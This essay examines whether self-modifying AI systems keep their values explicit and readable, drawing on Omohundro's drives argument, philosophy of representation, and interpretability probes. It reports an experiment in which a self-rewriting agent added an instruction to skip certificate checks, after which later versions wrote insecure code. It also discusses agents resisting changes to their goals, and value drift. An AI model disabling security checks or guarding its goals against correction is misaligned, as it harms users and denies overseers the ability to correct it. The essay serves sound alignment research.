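# Whether a Self-Modifying AI Can Keep Its Values Explicit and Readable to Itself

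## Self-modifying systems and where their values are kept

A self-modifying AI system changes its own code, weights, memory or instructions, or builds a successor to replace it. These changes can make the system more capable, but they can also alter its values. AI safety researchers therefore ask whether a system could keep its values through a long series of modifications, and whether it would need to hold them in a form it could read.

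Much of the discussion starts from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk he gave in March 2008, uses the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot plays to win, but its program need not state that goal anywhere. Designers may encode an initial system's goals "implicitly in some complicated way" within an algorithm.

Suppose the chess robot's program consists of several thousand rules of thumb, such as "a rook is worth five pawns," "castle early," and "exchange pieces when ahead." Together these rules produce wins. The robot can edit its program and considers deleting the rule about exchanging pieces to make its search faster. How could it tell whether the deletion would preserve its goal?

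To judge the edit, the robot needs a standard that separates its goal from its present method of pursuing it. A better chess program makes different moves from a worse one, so rejecting every change in behaviour would reject every improvement, while accepting any faster program might let in one that steers for quick draws. If "win games" were stored separately from the rules for play, the robot could try both versions and count the wins. Otherwise, the rules are the only record of their own purpose. A mistake would also be serious, since a subtle change of goal affects everything the robot does afterwards. Omohundro concluded that self-improving systems would make their goals explicit, and in the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) he predicted that they would represent those goals as utility functions.

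### Agents and networks

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring something about. Omohundro similarly defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal, and he applied this definition to neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each situation. The chess robot's policy specifies a move for every position on the board and, once the robot can edit itself, a response to every proposed edit. Two programs that work quite differently inside can have the same policy.

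A utility function assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. In *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the chess robot's utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. Omohundro's talk uses utility functions to handle conflicting goals. A robot that should play checkers as well as chess needs a way to weigh one game against the other. Suppose a chess win counts 1 and a checkers win 0.5, and the robot has a 60% chance of winning its next game at chess and a 90% chance at checkers. Its expected utility is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for chess and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for checkers, so it plays chess. If a rewrite raised the checkers weight to 0.7, checkers would come to 0.63 and the robot would switch games, even though its skill at both was unchanged.

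Theorists often study idealised agents that store a utility function and consult it at every choice, but present-day language models work differently. A language model is a neural network, a program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Given the words "The capital of France is", the network puts a high probability on "Paris" as the next word. A large model has billions of weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each unit in one layer affects the units in the next. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay the same between conversations. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input. The same weights produce different activations for the sentence about France than for a description of a chess position.

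Fine-tuning means training an existing network further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples, so that its weights change. A developer might fine-tune a general model on ten thousand courteous customer-service replies, after which the model answers courteously by default. The new weights contain no written instruction to be courteous. But a value, in the broad sense, is whatever in a system makes it favour some outcomes or actions over others across many situations, so courtesy is still one of the model's values. A value is explicit if it sits in an identifiable internal state that the system uses when it chooses, and implicit if it shows in the system's choices but has no separate state. Whether the model's courtesy is explicit or implicit is an empirical question. A theorem about agents with a stored utility function cannot answer it, because the theorem assumes that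 the function is stored.

### What a system can change, and where a value could sit

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that make lasting changes to their own weights, prompts, memories, tools and workflows, and in some cases to the mechanism that produces the changes. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) divides a persistent language-model agent into five changeable layers and considers how easily a person can inspect each one. On a scale up to 1, Tallam scores the observability of a written self-description at 1.0, memory at 0.55 and self-modified weights at 0.15. These scores are illustrative, not measured, but their order is plausible.

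Values are easiest to read when they are kept in instructions, meaning any text the system reads at the start of each task, such as a file describing the character it should have. A reviewer can read a sentence like "give cautious answers", compare it with last week's version and restore the old wording. An agent with permission to edit the file can change its own conduct just as quickly. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a second agent and its own rewriting procedure. Some of the benchmark tasks used security certificates that no outside authority had vouched for, and the rewriting agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Although the instruction was readable, later versions kept it and wrote insecure code on harmless, unrelated tasks, even after further rounds of rewriting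 on a clean benchmark.

Memory holds records that the system stores for later retrieval, such as notes on what users liked. A value can exist there as a pattern across hundreds of entries, none of which states it. Tallam tested whether memory can preserve a disposition after the original instructions are restored. The agent, built on GPT-4.1 mini, began with a self-description that instructed it to reason carefully and within bounds. Tallam replaced this with one that instructed it to be concise and decisive, let the agent gather memories from users who rewarded speed and confidence, and then restored the original self-description without removing the memories. A second model scored the agent's answers to five ambiguous tasks, such as how to handle a suspicious payment. The score for the decisive style was 2.0 at baseline, 7.0 under the edited self-description with memories, and 5.4 after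 the restoration. By that measure, 68% of the shift survived, calculated as (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0).

Tallam calls this a narrow proof of concept. The design lacks a condition in which the agent gathered the same memories under its original description, so the users' taste for speed, rather than the edited text, may explain the whole residue. The result is still useful evidence about where the values are kept, because the stored memories were shaping the answers while the instructions were identical to the originals.

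A value can also be stored in code, the ordinary program that surrounds a network or replaces it. The chess robot's value could be a utility function in its own routine, or it could be spread across the order of the rules and the thresholds inside them. Even a separate routine needs careful reading. Omohundro's robot keeps a register of the games it has won, and a utility function that refers to the register may look much like one that refers to the games themselves. The two lead to different behavior once the robot can write to the register.

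The weights are harder to read than any of these. They store the results of three of Tallam's five layers: the initial training on a large body of text, the later training that shapes the model's conduct, and any further training the agent carries out on itself. Anyone with access can print every weight of a network and learn almost nothing about the network's values. The weights also affect how the more readable places work. Tallam compares the self-description to an instruction and the weights to the interpreter of that instruction. After a round of fine-tuning, the sentence "give cautious answers" can lead to different answers even if its wording hasn't changed.

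A system that builds its successor makes its changes indirectly, by choosing the training examples, the scoring rule or the tests that a candidate must pass. For a chess program, the value might be a scoring rule that awards one point per win. Pu and colleagues write learning as h = A(B, E), where the learning system A takes experience E and an inductive bias B and returns a learned policy h. The inductive bias is whatever guides the choice among policies that fit the same experience equally well. In conventional machine learning, people usually fix B in advance. Pu and colleagues define recursive self-improvement as a system improving B on its own and also revising the rule it uses to update B.

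The formula shows why the builder's value may not reach the successor. Two candidate chess programs can fit every training game equally well and still play differently in positions the training never covered, and B determines which one is chosen. If the scoring rule contains the builder's value but B favours a policy that wins for some incidental reason, the successor can pass every test without having the value.

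### Three readers of a value

A value is legible to a reader who can read it with reasonable effort, so legibility depends on the reader. Tallam's observability scores are meant for human overseers. For a system that modifies itself, the relevant readers are an outside researcher with a probe, a checking component inside the system, and the model when it reports on itself.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. To study a chess-playing network, a researcher could record its activations in several thousand positions, label each position by whether the network went on to play for a win or a draw, and train the probe to predict the label. If the probe succeeds on new positions, the activations carry information about which one the network will play for. The network gains nothing from this, because the probe is separate from it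 and does not affect its next move or rewrite.

A checking component examines a proposed modification before it takes effect. In an idealised agent, this could be a routine that uses the stored utility function to estimate how much utility the old and new versions would bring, and rejects the new version if it would bring less. The routine needs the value in a format it can compute with, but that format can be useless to people. For example, the routine could use a table with a million numerical entries, which would store the value explicitly but be unreadable to a human.

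A self-report is a model's answer to a question about its own states or dispositions. Of the three methods, self-report takes the least effort, and its results come in plain language. But a language model has trained on a great deal of human writing, including writing about chess programs and AI. It can produce the sentence "I play to win" because people often write that about chess players, whatever actually drives its moves. Even if the sentence is true, it counts as introspection only if the state it describes caused the model to produce it.

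Values that one of these readers can read may not be readable to another. Omohundro's robot has to evaluate its own rewrites, so it must be able to read its values itself. A laboratory's probe would not let it do so unless someone built the probe into the robot. A fluent self-description would not be enough either, unless the state behind the description also governed which rewrites the robot accepted.

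### How far AI systems build their successors today

AI systems already do much of the work on their successors, under human supervision. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, with people still choosing the goals. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* followed in September. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. That means Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, and it works fully autonomously in no measured area. Both figures are self-reported. On 5 November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an outside review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic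 in October 2026*. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and that human researchers remained in control. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. On 10 November the company stated in a securities filing that it had met its own safety threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Anthropic based that determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones.

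## What makes a value explicit

The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The criticism was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But the rival program had no line of code or stored state that meant "get the queen out early". In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) discussed the story and described several ways a program could come to have such a tendency.

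A chess program's tendency to bring its queen out early could come from the order in which it considers its pieces. Suppose it starts with the weakest and turns to a stronger piece only when no weaker one has an acceptable move. This can lead to early queen moves if the programmers wrote the scoring routine for the later stages of the game, so that it gives high marks to aggressive moves. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the weaker pieces score badly and the program soon reaches the queen, even though the order looks like a safeguard against that. In another of Cummins's versions, the tendency depends partly on the opponents. The program's tactics for controlling the centre are poor, good players exploit them, and bringing out the queen becomes the only way to protect its knights.

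The program could also contain a plain instruction to deploy the queen if it is early in the game. Cummins says that even this program does not believe it should deploy its queen. It executes the instruction without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. It does represent the position on the board, because it builds a record of it, stores that record and consults it when working out a move.

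Cummins contrasts these programs with one that has a general rule to set a goal of deploying its highest-rated piece. Early in the game that piece is the queen, so the running program stores the goal "deploy the queen" in memory, although no programmer wrote that goal. This preference is explicit, but someone who read only the source code could easily miss it.

Cummins remarks in a note that the difference between executing a rule and representing it matters only if the system is to alter its own rules, because then it has to represent them. Omohundro's robot is such a system, and it can open its own program file and inspect each line. But in the version with the badly tuned scoring routine, the lines concern the order of the pieces and the marks for aggression, so the robot could read all of them and still not find its preference for early queen moves.

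### Structure and cost

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn held that the mind works on symbols much as a computer does. In their view, as Steiner (2005) describes it in *Mental Explicitness*, a system represents something explicitly only when a distinct physical unit encodes it through the unit's own form, as a written word does. An entry reading "checkers win: 0.5" in the chess robot's table of utilities would qualify. The weights of a neural network generally would not, since the same numbers can store many things at once. The psychologists Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner require only an internal state whose function is to indicate the content. Steiner objects that this leaves too much open, because if network weights also count as indicating things, it is unclear what remains implicit.

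Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that some rules cannot be explicit. If a system had to look up every rule, it would need a further rule for applying the one it had looked up, and so on without end, so it must follow some rules without looking them up. The same holds for a utility function. The robot can store "chess win 1, checkers win 0.5", but it also needs an instruction to take the action with the highest expected utility, and it must simply execute that instruction. If an edit changed "highest" to "lowest" in that instruction, the stored function would be intact and the robot would play to lose.

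The cognitive scientist David Kirsh, in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), tied explicitness to how readily a system can use the information it has. The less computation a system needs to extract something from a representation, the more explicit that thing is. He later illustrated this with the number 5. A reader gets the number immediately from the numeral "5" but has to calculate it from "the fifth root of 3,125", and "the 17th root of 762,939,453,125" takes longer still, unless the reader has memorised the powers of five. On this account, explicitness comes in degrees and depends on who is reading. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) proposes a middle position, which keeps a requirement about structure but also treats explicitness as a matter of degree.

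Whether some state of the robot holds its utility function is a fact about the robot, but the work needed to read that state depends on the reader. Kirsh's measure is therefore a good measure of legibility, but it shouldn't define "explicit". If it did, an encrypted utility function would be explicit to a robot with the key and implicit to an engineer without it, even though the function guided the robot's moves in the same way for both readers.

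### Information, use and misrepresentation

It can be hard even to find the relevant state in a neural network. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the network's input. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

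Harding tests for information with a probe. Suppose a network reads sentences, and the property Z is whether the subject is singular or plural. If the two are equally common, someone who has not seen the sentence has an uncertainty, or entropy, of H(Z) = 1 bit. Someone who knows the activations h has a remaining uncertainty of H(Z | h). The activations carry the difference:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

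Nobody can calculate H(Z | h) directly for a large network, but a probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, is an upper bound on it. If a probe's expected error is 0.3 bits, the activations therefore carry at least 0.7 bits about the subject. Carrying information about something is a weak requirement. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), which connects probes with older theories of representation, gives the standard example that smoke carries information about fire.

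Harding proposes testing whether a network uses information about a property by reducing that information in the activations, leaving them otherwise unchanged, and checking whether the output gets worse. One of her examples is the sentence "The man with the children ... at us", which is missing its verb. A network that tracks the subject's number will assign a higher probability to "waves" than to "wave". Once researchers remove the information about number, it should assign the two about equal probability.

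Nobody knows how the later layers decode the information, so Harding requires a change that makes every plausible successful probe less certain. The same activations may also carry the sentence's grammatical structure, and a change that damaged that structure too could produce the same result for a different reason.

Kenneth Li and colleagues combined the two tests on a network they trained to play the board game Othello, as Chalmers (2025) describes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. They used probes to read the board from the network's activations, including whether a black tile lay on e4. When they altered the activations to correspond to a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile. This is much better evidence that the network represents the board than the probe's success alone.

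Harding includes misrepresentation as a criterion because representations should help to explain a network's failures. In an invented example, a network wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical because it has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves the criterion out, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for its purposes. The criterion also fits values badly. A state that represents e4 as black is wrong if the tile is white, but the goal of winning is not wrong when the robot loses. A record the goal depends on can still be wrong, such as a register that shows more wins than the robot has had.

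The information test also needs adapting, because Harding's properties vary from one input to the next, while a value is supposed to stay the same. If a network always plays to win, there is no uncertainty about which result it prefers, so H(Z) = 0 and the formula gives zero information whatever the network encodes. Researchers can probe for the value only if they make it vary, for example by training several versions of the network with different goals. Chalmers's distinction between occurrent and dispositional attitudes helps to explain the problem. Occurrent attitudes are active at a given time, and a network would encode them in its activations. Dispositional attitudes are usually inactive, and a network would encode them in its weights. A lasting preference for winning could therefore be stored in the weights and show in the activations only when the network has a relevant choice to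 make.

### Representing a goal and holding it

Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for explaining an AI system through its propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be hot outside. Each consists of a proposition and an attitude towards it, and researchers need to know both. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, it might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". If it represents that banks often refuse loans to a certain group, it might believe this or have it as a goal.

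Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a record of a system's most relevant attitudes over time. A chess program's log might list the goal of winning, then 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. Existing probes are far from producing such a log. Chalmers notes that they apply to belief-like states and that it is not obvious how to extend them to goals.

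Fiction shows why goals are harder. Suppose a language model is writing a story whose villain plans to poison a town's reservoir. The model has to keep track of the plan to write convincing dialogue. A probe might well detect the internal state that represents the plan, and the villain's lines would get worse if researchers removed that information. The state would pass the tests for information and use, although the model has no tendency to poison anything. The model uses the state to work out what a character would say, whereas a goal of its own would affect which outcomes it tried to bring about.

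Chalmers cites the principle that a system desires something, roughly, when it acts in a way that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. This distinguishes holding a goal from only representing it. To test for the difference, researchers could put the model in charge of the pumps in a simulated water plant, outside the story, and see whether the same state makes it more likely to poison the water. If the state has no such effect, the model represents the villain's goal without holding it.

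A model told to play the villain while it runs the pumps is a less clear case. It might carry out the villain's plan, and the villain's goal would then guide its actions during that task. But a value has to shape choices across many situations, so the goal would become one of the model's values only if it kept shaping the model's choices after the role ended.

### Six cases

A state counts as an explicit value only if the system uses it to choose its own actions, not just to describe someone else's choices, such as a villain's plan.

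Chalmers is willing to say that a thermostat has a goal, such as 70 degrees, in a sense that does not require a mind. If the thermostat has a dial, its target is explicit, because the device compares the dial's position with the temperature, and turning the dial changes when the heating comes on. A simpler device might use a metal strip that bends and breaks the circuit at one fixed temperature. Its target is implicit, because no part of the device stores the target separately from the switching.

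The preference for early queen moves in Dennett's chess program is implicit because, as Dennett describes the program, none of its states has that content. The preference would be explicit in Cummins's variant, where the running program constructs the goal.

A stored utility function is explicit if the routine that chooses the robot's moves uses it. Storage alone is not enough because, as Cummins points out, a rule in memory does nothing until the program passes control to it. If no routine ever reads the utility function, it is not one of the robot's values at all.

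Suppose the robot stores its utility function encrypted and decrypts it for each choice. The value is as explicit as before, but engineers without the key cannot read it. A checking component that has the key could still use the function to compare two versions of the program.

A system prompt is text that a developer places before every conversation with a model. A sentence in it such as "give cautious answers" is easy to identify, and researchers can test whether the model uses it by deleting it and comparing the answers. If the answers become less cautious across many subjects, the value is explicit. If nothing changes, the sentence is not one of the model's values. A goal's presence in the prompt does not show that the model holds it, because a prompt can also describe a villain's goals.

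A direction in activation space is a fixed pattern of changes to a network's activations, which at any one point form a list of perhaps thousands of numbers. Researchers can add the pattern and watch how the output changes. Chalmers discusses work on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that used a sparse auto-encoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations as about 100 active features out of 34 million. One feature corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model talked obsessively about the bridge. Another was active when the model was being sycophantic. As Chalmers says, a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so this feature could mark a trait of the model's behaviour rather than a goal of pleasing people.

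Adding a pattern shows that the later layers respond to it, but doing so may put the network into a state it never enters by itself. A value direction is explicit if it is also active when the network makes ordinary choices, and if removing it weakens the preference across many of those choices. Researchers have begun to run such experiments.

### Explicit, legible and in control

Being explicit and being legible to some reader are separate conditions, and neither determines how much a value affects what the system does. A value controls behaviour if it determines most of the choices it applies to, so that changing the value would change those choices.

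| Case | Explicit | Legible | In control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with a dial | Yes | Yes, to anyone who can see the dial | Yes |
| Dennett's program | No | To opponents who watch it play, but hard to find in the code | Yes, in the opening |
| Stored utility function | Yes, if the robot consults it | To a checking component; to people, if the format is simple | Yes, if nothing overrides it |
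| Encrypted utility function | Yes, if the robot decrypts and consults it | Only to readers with the key | Yes, if nothing overrides it |
| Sentence in a system prompt | Yes, if the model uses it to choose | Yes, to anyone who can see the prompt | Varies, since training or memories can outweigh it |
| Direction in activation space | Yes, if ordinary choices depend on it | To a researcher with a suitable probe | Depends on the size of its effect |

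A system may be unable to read a value it uses. Steiner notes that a representation in a system need not be a representation for that system, since people can never become conscious of most of what their visual system processes.

Each condition can also hold when the other two fail. Suppose the chess robot gives elegant moves a tiny bonus. It stores the size of the bonus in an encrypted file and includes the bonus in every calculation, but this affects its choice only when two moves are otherwise almost equal. The preference for elegance is explicit, though it is neither legible to the engineers nor in control.

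Now suppose that the robot always searches the board from left to right and breaks ties by playing the move it considered first. The resulting preference for moves on the left is legible to a programmer from a few lines of code, although no state represents it and ties are too rare for it to matter much.

A large network might avoid risky positions in nearly every game because of small influences spread across its billions of weights. This caution would control its play without being explicit, and an engineer with only the weights could not read it.

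## The argument that self-improving systems will make their goals explicit

Omohundro returned to this argument in several papers and talks. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he asked whether a system would still behave as intended after many generations of self-improvement. He concluded that self-improvement makes systems converge on one architecture, which he took from the mathematician John von Neumann's work on economics. Such an agent keeps its utility function separate from its beliefs, which it holds as probabilities.

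He expected this for two reasons. A system that has stated its goals clearly can protect them when it changes itself, and a system with consistent preferences doesn't waste its resources. These reasons rest on different assumptions and face different objections.

### Keeping goals through later changes

The argument about later changes has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The system predicts the effects of its actions and chooses the actions that best serve its goals.
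2. It foresees that future versions of itself will make further modifications.
3. It wants those modifications to serve the goals it has now.
4. Goals that are only implicit in a complex program are unlikely to survive modification.
5. The system will therefore state its goals explicitly.

The first premise requires only that a system have some ability to model the effects of actions and reason about them, as Omohundro said in his March 2008 talk. But the model has to include the system itself. An ordinary chess program doesn't meet this condition, because it looks many moves ahead on the board but can't predict what would happen if someone changed its code.

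Further modifications are likely because an improvement takes resources once and benefits the system for as long as it runs. If the chess robot spends a day finding a way to search twice as fast, it loses a day's games and plays better in every game afterwards. Its successors will have the same incentive. Omohundro doubted that designers could prevent such changes by forbidding the system to edit itself. The system could build a second program to carry out the forbidden computations, or add a new layer of software on top of the protected code and edit that instead.

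The third premise holds because such an agent judges possible futures by its present goals, even futures in which its goals have changed. In a November 2007 talk, Omohundro compared this to a person deciding whether to try crack cocaine. The person can foresee becoming an addict who feels total bliss and still judge that life to be terrible. The chess robot could likewise foresee becoming content to play checkers, and reject that change because it would then win fewer games of chess.

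The conclusion that the robot has to write its goals down also depends on the fourth premise, which is a claim about programs. Omohundro (2008) held that if a system's objectives are "only implicit in the structure of a complex circuit or program", later modifications are unlikely to preserve them. In his talk, he gave the example of an agent that loves books but has not defined its goals clearly. A random change, or a suggestion from an arsonist, might leave it with the goal of burning books.

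### The cost of inconsistent preferences

Omohundro's other argument would apply even to a system that expected no further modifications. Everything a system does uses space, time, matter or energy, and he calls a flaw a "vulnerability" if it makes the system spend these resources with no benefit by its own standards. His example in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* is an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley.

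Suppose the agent starts in Palo Alto and each trip costs $10 in fuel. It goes to San Francisco, then to Berkeley, then back to Palo Alto, each time because it prefers the next city to the one it is in. It has spent $30 and is back where it began, with the same reason to set off again.

An agent that gave each city a number and always preferred the higher one could not get into this loop. The three preferences would require:

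u(San Francisco) > u(Palo Alto)
u(Berkeley) > u(San Francisco)
u(Palo Alto) > u(Berkeley)

The first two lines imply that Berkeley has a higher number than Palo Alto, which contradicts the third.

Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern extended this reasoning in the 1940s to choices with known odds, such as bets on a roulette wheel. Later theorists extended it to cases like horse races, where people can reasonably disagree about the odds. An agent with inconsistent preferences or beliefs may accept a series of bets that together lose it money whatever happens. According to the resulting expected utility theorem, an agent with no such weaknesses behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, for some utility function and set of probabilities.

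The original versions of the theorem began with axioms that a rational agent was supposed to accept. Omohundro thought it would be hard to show that an AI with a complicated history obeyed any particular axioms. He argued instead that violating them puts a system at a disadvantage, which gives it a reason to correct itself.

Evolution removes only the flaws that an animal's surroundings expose. Omohundro remembered a male bird that mistook its reflection in his family's car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. In a world full of shiny bumpers, males that ignored them would have more offspring. A self-improving AI could search its own program for such flaws before any situation exposed them.

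The city example does not clearly show contradictory preferences. As *Consistencies as meta preferences* points out, someone who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend weekends in San Jose has good reason to keep travelling between them. This person wants to be in San Francisco on Monday morning and in San Jose on Saturday. A utility function can represent these preferences without contradiction if the outcomes include the day of the week.

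Under Omohundro's definition, a trip is wasteful only if it brings no benefit by the agent's own standards. The agent therefore has to know something about those standards before it can tell whether a loop in its behavior is a flaw or a routine that benefits it. A robot that found a loop in its travel rules could not decide whether to remove it just by adding up the cost of fuel.

### Behaving as if one had a utility function

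If the description of an outcome can include the day, it can also include everything that has happened so far and the action the agent takes next. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, uses this to show that every policy maximises some utility function. Let h be the history up to a given moment and a an action. Then define:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

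Over 100 steps the policy scores 100. Any policy that departs from it even once scores 99 or less, so the original is the best possible policy by this measure.

Shah applies this to a robot that does nothing but twitch. The formula assigns a utility of 1 to each twitch the robot was going to make anyway, so the robot counts as a perfect maximiser of expected utility. No one could exploit it with a series of bets, because it has no preferences in the ordinary sense. Its whole program might be two motor commands in a loop. So we can infer almost nothing about what a system stores from its behaving as if it maximised some utility function.

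Omohundro counts only goal-seeking systems as intelligent, so the twitching robot is not a counterexample to his argument. Shah argues that the goal-directedness comes from this definition and can't come from the theorem. Shah also expects an agent that maximises an explicit utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because an agent can explicitly represent only a relatively simple function. But Omohundro needs the converse, that an agent with goals will store them explicitly.

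A goal-directed agent can also become consistent without storing a utility function. Suppose the travelling agent has three rules: from Palo Alto, drive to San Francisco; from San Francisco, drive to Berkeley; from Berkeley, drive to Palo Alto. It notices that it is wasting fuel and deletes the last rule. From then on it drives to Berkeley and stays there, as if it had assigned utilities of 3 to Berkeley, 2 to San Francisco and 1 to Palo Alto. But its program contains only the two remaining rules and none of these numbers.

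In the November 2007 talk, Omohundro claimed that a system will choose to have a utility function because it requires few additional resources compared with other ways of representing preferences and makes circular preferences impossible. For example, an agent that stored a separate preference for every pair of 100 cities would need 4,950 entries. It would have to check them for loops, and any later edit could introduce a new one. If it instead stored one number for each city, rating how much it prefers that city, it could change any of the 100 numbers without creating a loop.

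This is a good reason to use numbers if the agent already has a list of preferences. The chess robot has only rules for choosing moves, so it would first have to work out which outcomes those rules serve, and this could take far more resources than storing the answer. Omohundro expected systems to remove their irrationalities only where doing so did not take too many resources. A robot that lost $30 a year to a rare loop would have little reason to study its own program at length.

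### Would a system without stated goals want to state them?

*Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, quotes Omohundro's passage about implicit goals and asks why anyone should believe it. The poster imagines an AI without a goal-directed design, whose program happens to make intelligent decisions. Observers could describe it as pursuing goals, but it would have no evident reason to stabilise them. The poster suspects that people expect otherwise because they have the word "goal" themselves, so the idea of discovering one's true goals makes sense to them.

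The essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a machine of this kind. The robot's program only tells it to find things that appear blue and shoot them with a laser, though an observer might think it is trying to reduce the amount of blue in the world. Suppose the robot could install software updates, and someone offered it one that made it shoot green things instead. It would have no grounds for refusing, because it has no routine for comparing a future with more blue to one with less. Omohundro's argument doesn't apply to this robot because the argument's first premise is false of it.

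Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion thought the argument was circular. In this commenter's view, Omohundro assumes an entity with certain properties and then shows that it has them, but more capable AI programs show no tendency to be built that way. The commenter added that chess programs play better than any human and have none of the drives Omohundro predicted. Others replied that a chess program can't represent anything beyond the board, and that the argument is about systems with general intelligence.

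The commenter has been right so far about how people build AI, since developers do not write a utility function into today's language models. But Omohundro was predicting what systems would become after they modified themselves, and we can't tell from their original design whether he was right.

There is also an argument that capable systems will become goal-directed however they start out. *Early stage goal-directednesss* claims that an AI could not do months or years of open-ended research without noticing subproblems, setting new goals and searching persistently for new approaches. An AI able to redesign itself would presumably need these abilities. This is a plausible account of research, but it doesn't establish how far the goals extend. An AI might pursue a month-long project persistently and have no preference about what its successor works on.

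The most careful defence of Omohundro in the LessWrong discussion came from a commenter who described an agent as something whose actions steer future events towards its goals. The commenter argued that an agent's own future design is one of the things it can most easily control. If it builds a successor with different goals, the successor will steer events elsewhere, and the original agent will have failed to serve its own goals. The commenter therefore saw building a successor as a goal-directed action like any other, and argued that because it includes specifying the successor's goals, the agent has to find out what its own goals are.

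Another participant objected to this last step. A person can produce a composite number, which has factors other than 1 and itself, without listing those factors. For example, subtracting 49 from 8,100 gives 8,051, which is 83 × 97, but neither factor appears in the subtraction. In the same way, an agent could build a successor that shares its goals without specifying those goals.

The first commenter agreed that the specification need not be explicit. The successor's goals only have to be close enough to the original's, and the agent need not prove that they are. This concession leaves the first three premises intact, but an agent that satisfies them does not need an explicit goal if it can build a suitable successor some other way. Whether it can do so depends on the modification.

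### A faster copy and a new design

The simplest modification is to move the same program to faster hardware. Suppose the chess robot copies its several thousand rules of thumb, unchanged, to a processor that runs ten times as fast. If it always looks exactly eight moves ahead, it will choose the same moves as before in a tenth of the time. Its goal of winning survives, although no part of the program states it. The robot can make sure the goal survives by comparing the two files bit by bit, even if it doesn't know that it plays to win.

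However, if the robot searches until its time runs out, the faster processor will let it look further ahead, and some of its moves will change. It will probably win more often. But a tendency like the one in Dennett's chess program to bring the queen out early might disappear once the robot could see far enough ahead to notice its opponent chasing the queen around the board. An exact copy is sure to preserve every implicit value only if speed doesn't affect the system's choices.

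Some changes to the code are almost as safe. In his Singularity Summit talk, Omohundro predicted that self-improving systems would rewrite their software to use memory more efficiently. For example, they might keep data compressed in main memory and expand it only when moving it to the processor's faster cache. A correct change of this kind gives the same output for every input. The robot could prove that the two versions were equivalent, or test them on millions of positions, and it wouldn't need to refer to winning in either case. Many of the efficiency improvements Omohundro expected therefore don't require an explicit goal.

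A new decision procedure is harder to check. Suppose the robot is choosing a search guided by a neural network to replace its rules of thumb. A better program has to make some different moves, so the robot might accept a candidate that agrees with the old program in 90% of positions. But one candidate that meets this standard might win endgames that the old program drew, while another might settle for safe draws in games that the old program would have won. To choose between them, the robot has to know that the purpose of its old rules was to win.

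Omohundro's later account fits this case better than his 2008 wording. In *rational agents have universal drives*, he connects explicit utility functions with complete redesign, because a system that is going to redesign itself completely needs a precise model of its current design, especially its utility function. This claim is narrower and more convincing than the claim that goals in a complex program are unlikely to survive modification.

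An implicit goal might still survive a redesign if the system tests its successors well. *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* argues that the main danger is a very specific kind of bug that leaves a program behaving almost exactly as intended but subtly changes what it optimises. Such bugs are probably much easier to avoid than bugs in general, and ordinary testing can give fairly high confidence that they are absent. Earlier versions of a system can also watch their successors and check that the changes work as intended.

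How much this helps the chess robot depends on what the earlier version looks for. If it has only its rules of thumb, it will object when the new version declines to exchange pieces while ahead, even in a position where declining wins the game. Counting wins would make it a better judge, but would also give it an explicit standard for judging its successor. A person could instead count the wins and reject any version that won less often. The robot's goal could then survive a redesign without being explicit anywhere in the robot.

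### When values would freeze

The LessWrong discussion also quotes a prediction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, from his essay *What I Think, If Not Why*. He describes an AI that at first improves itself haphazardly, making changes that help overall but may introduce value drift, an unintended change in its values over successive modifications. Later it becomes intelligent enough to guarantee the results of its self-improvement, "at which point its values freeze (forever)."

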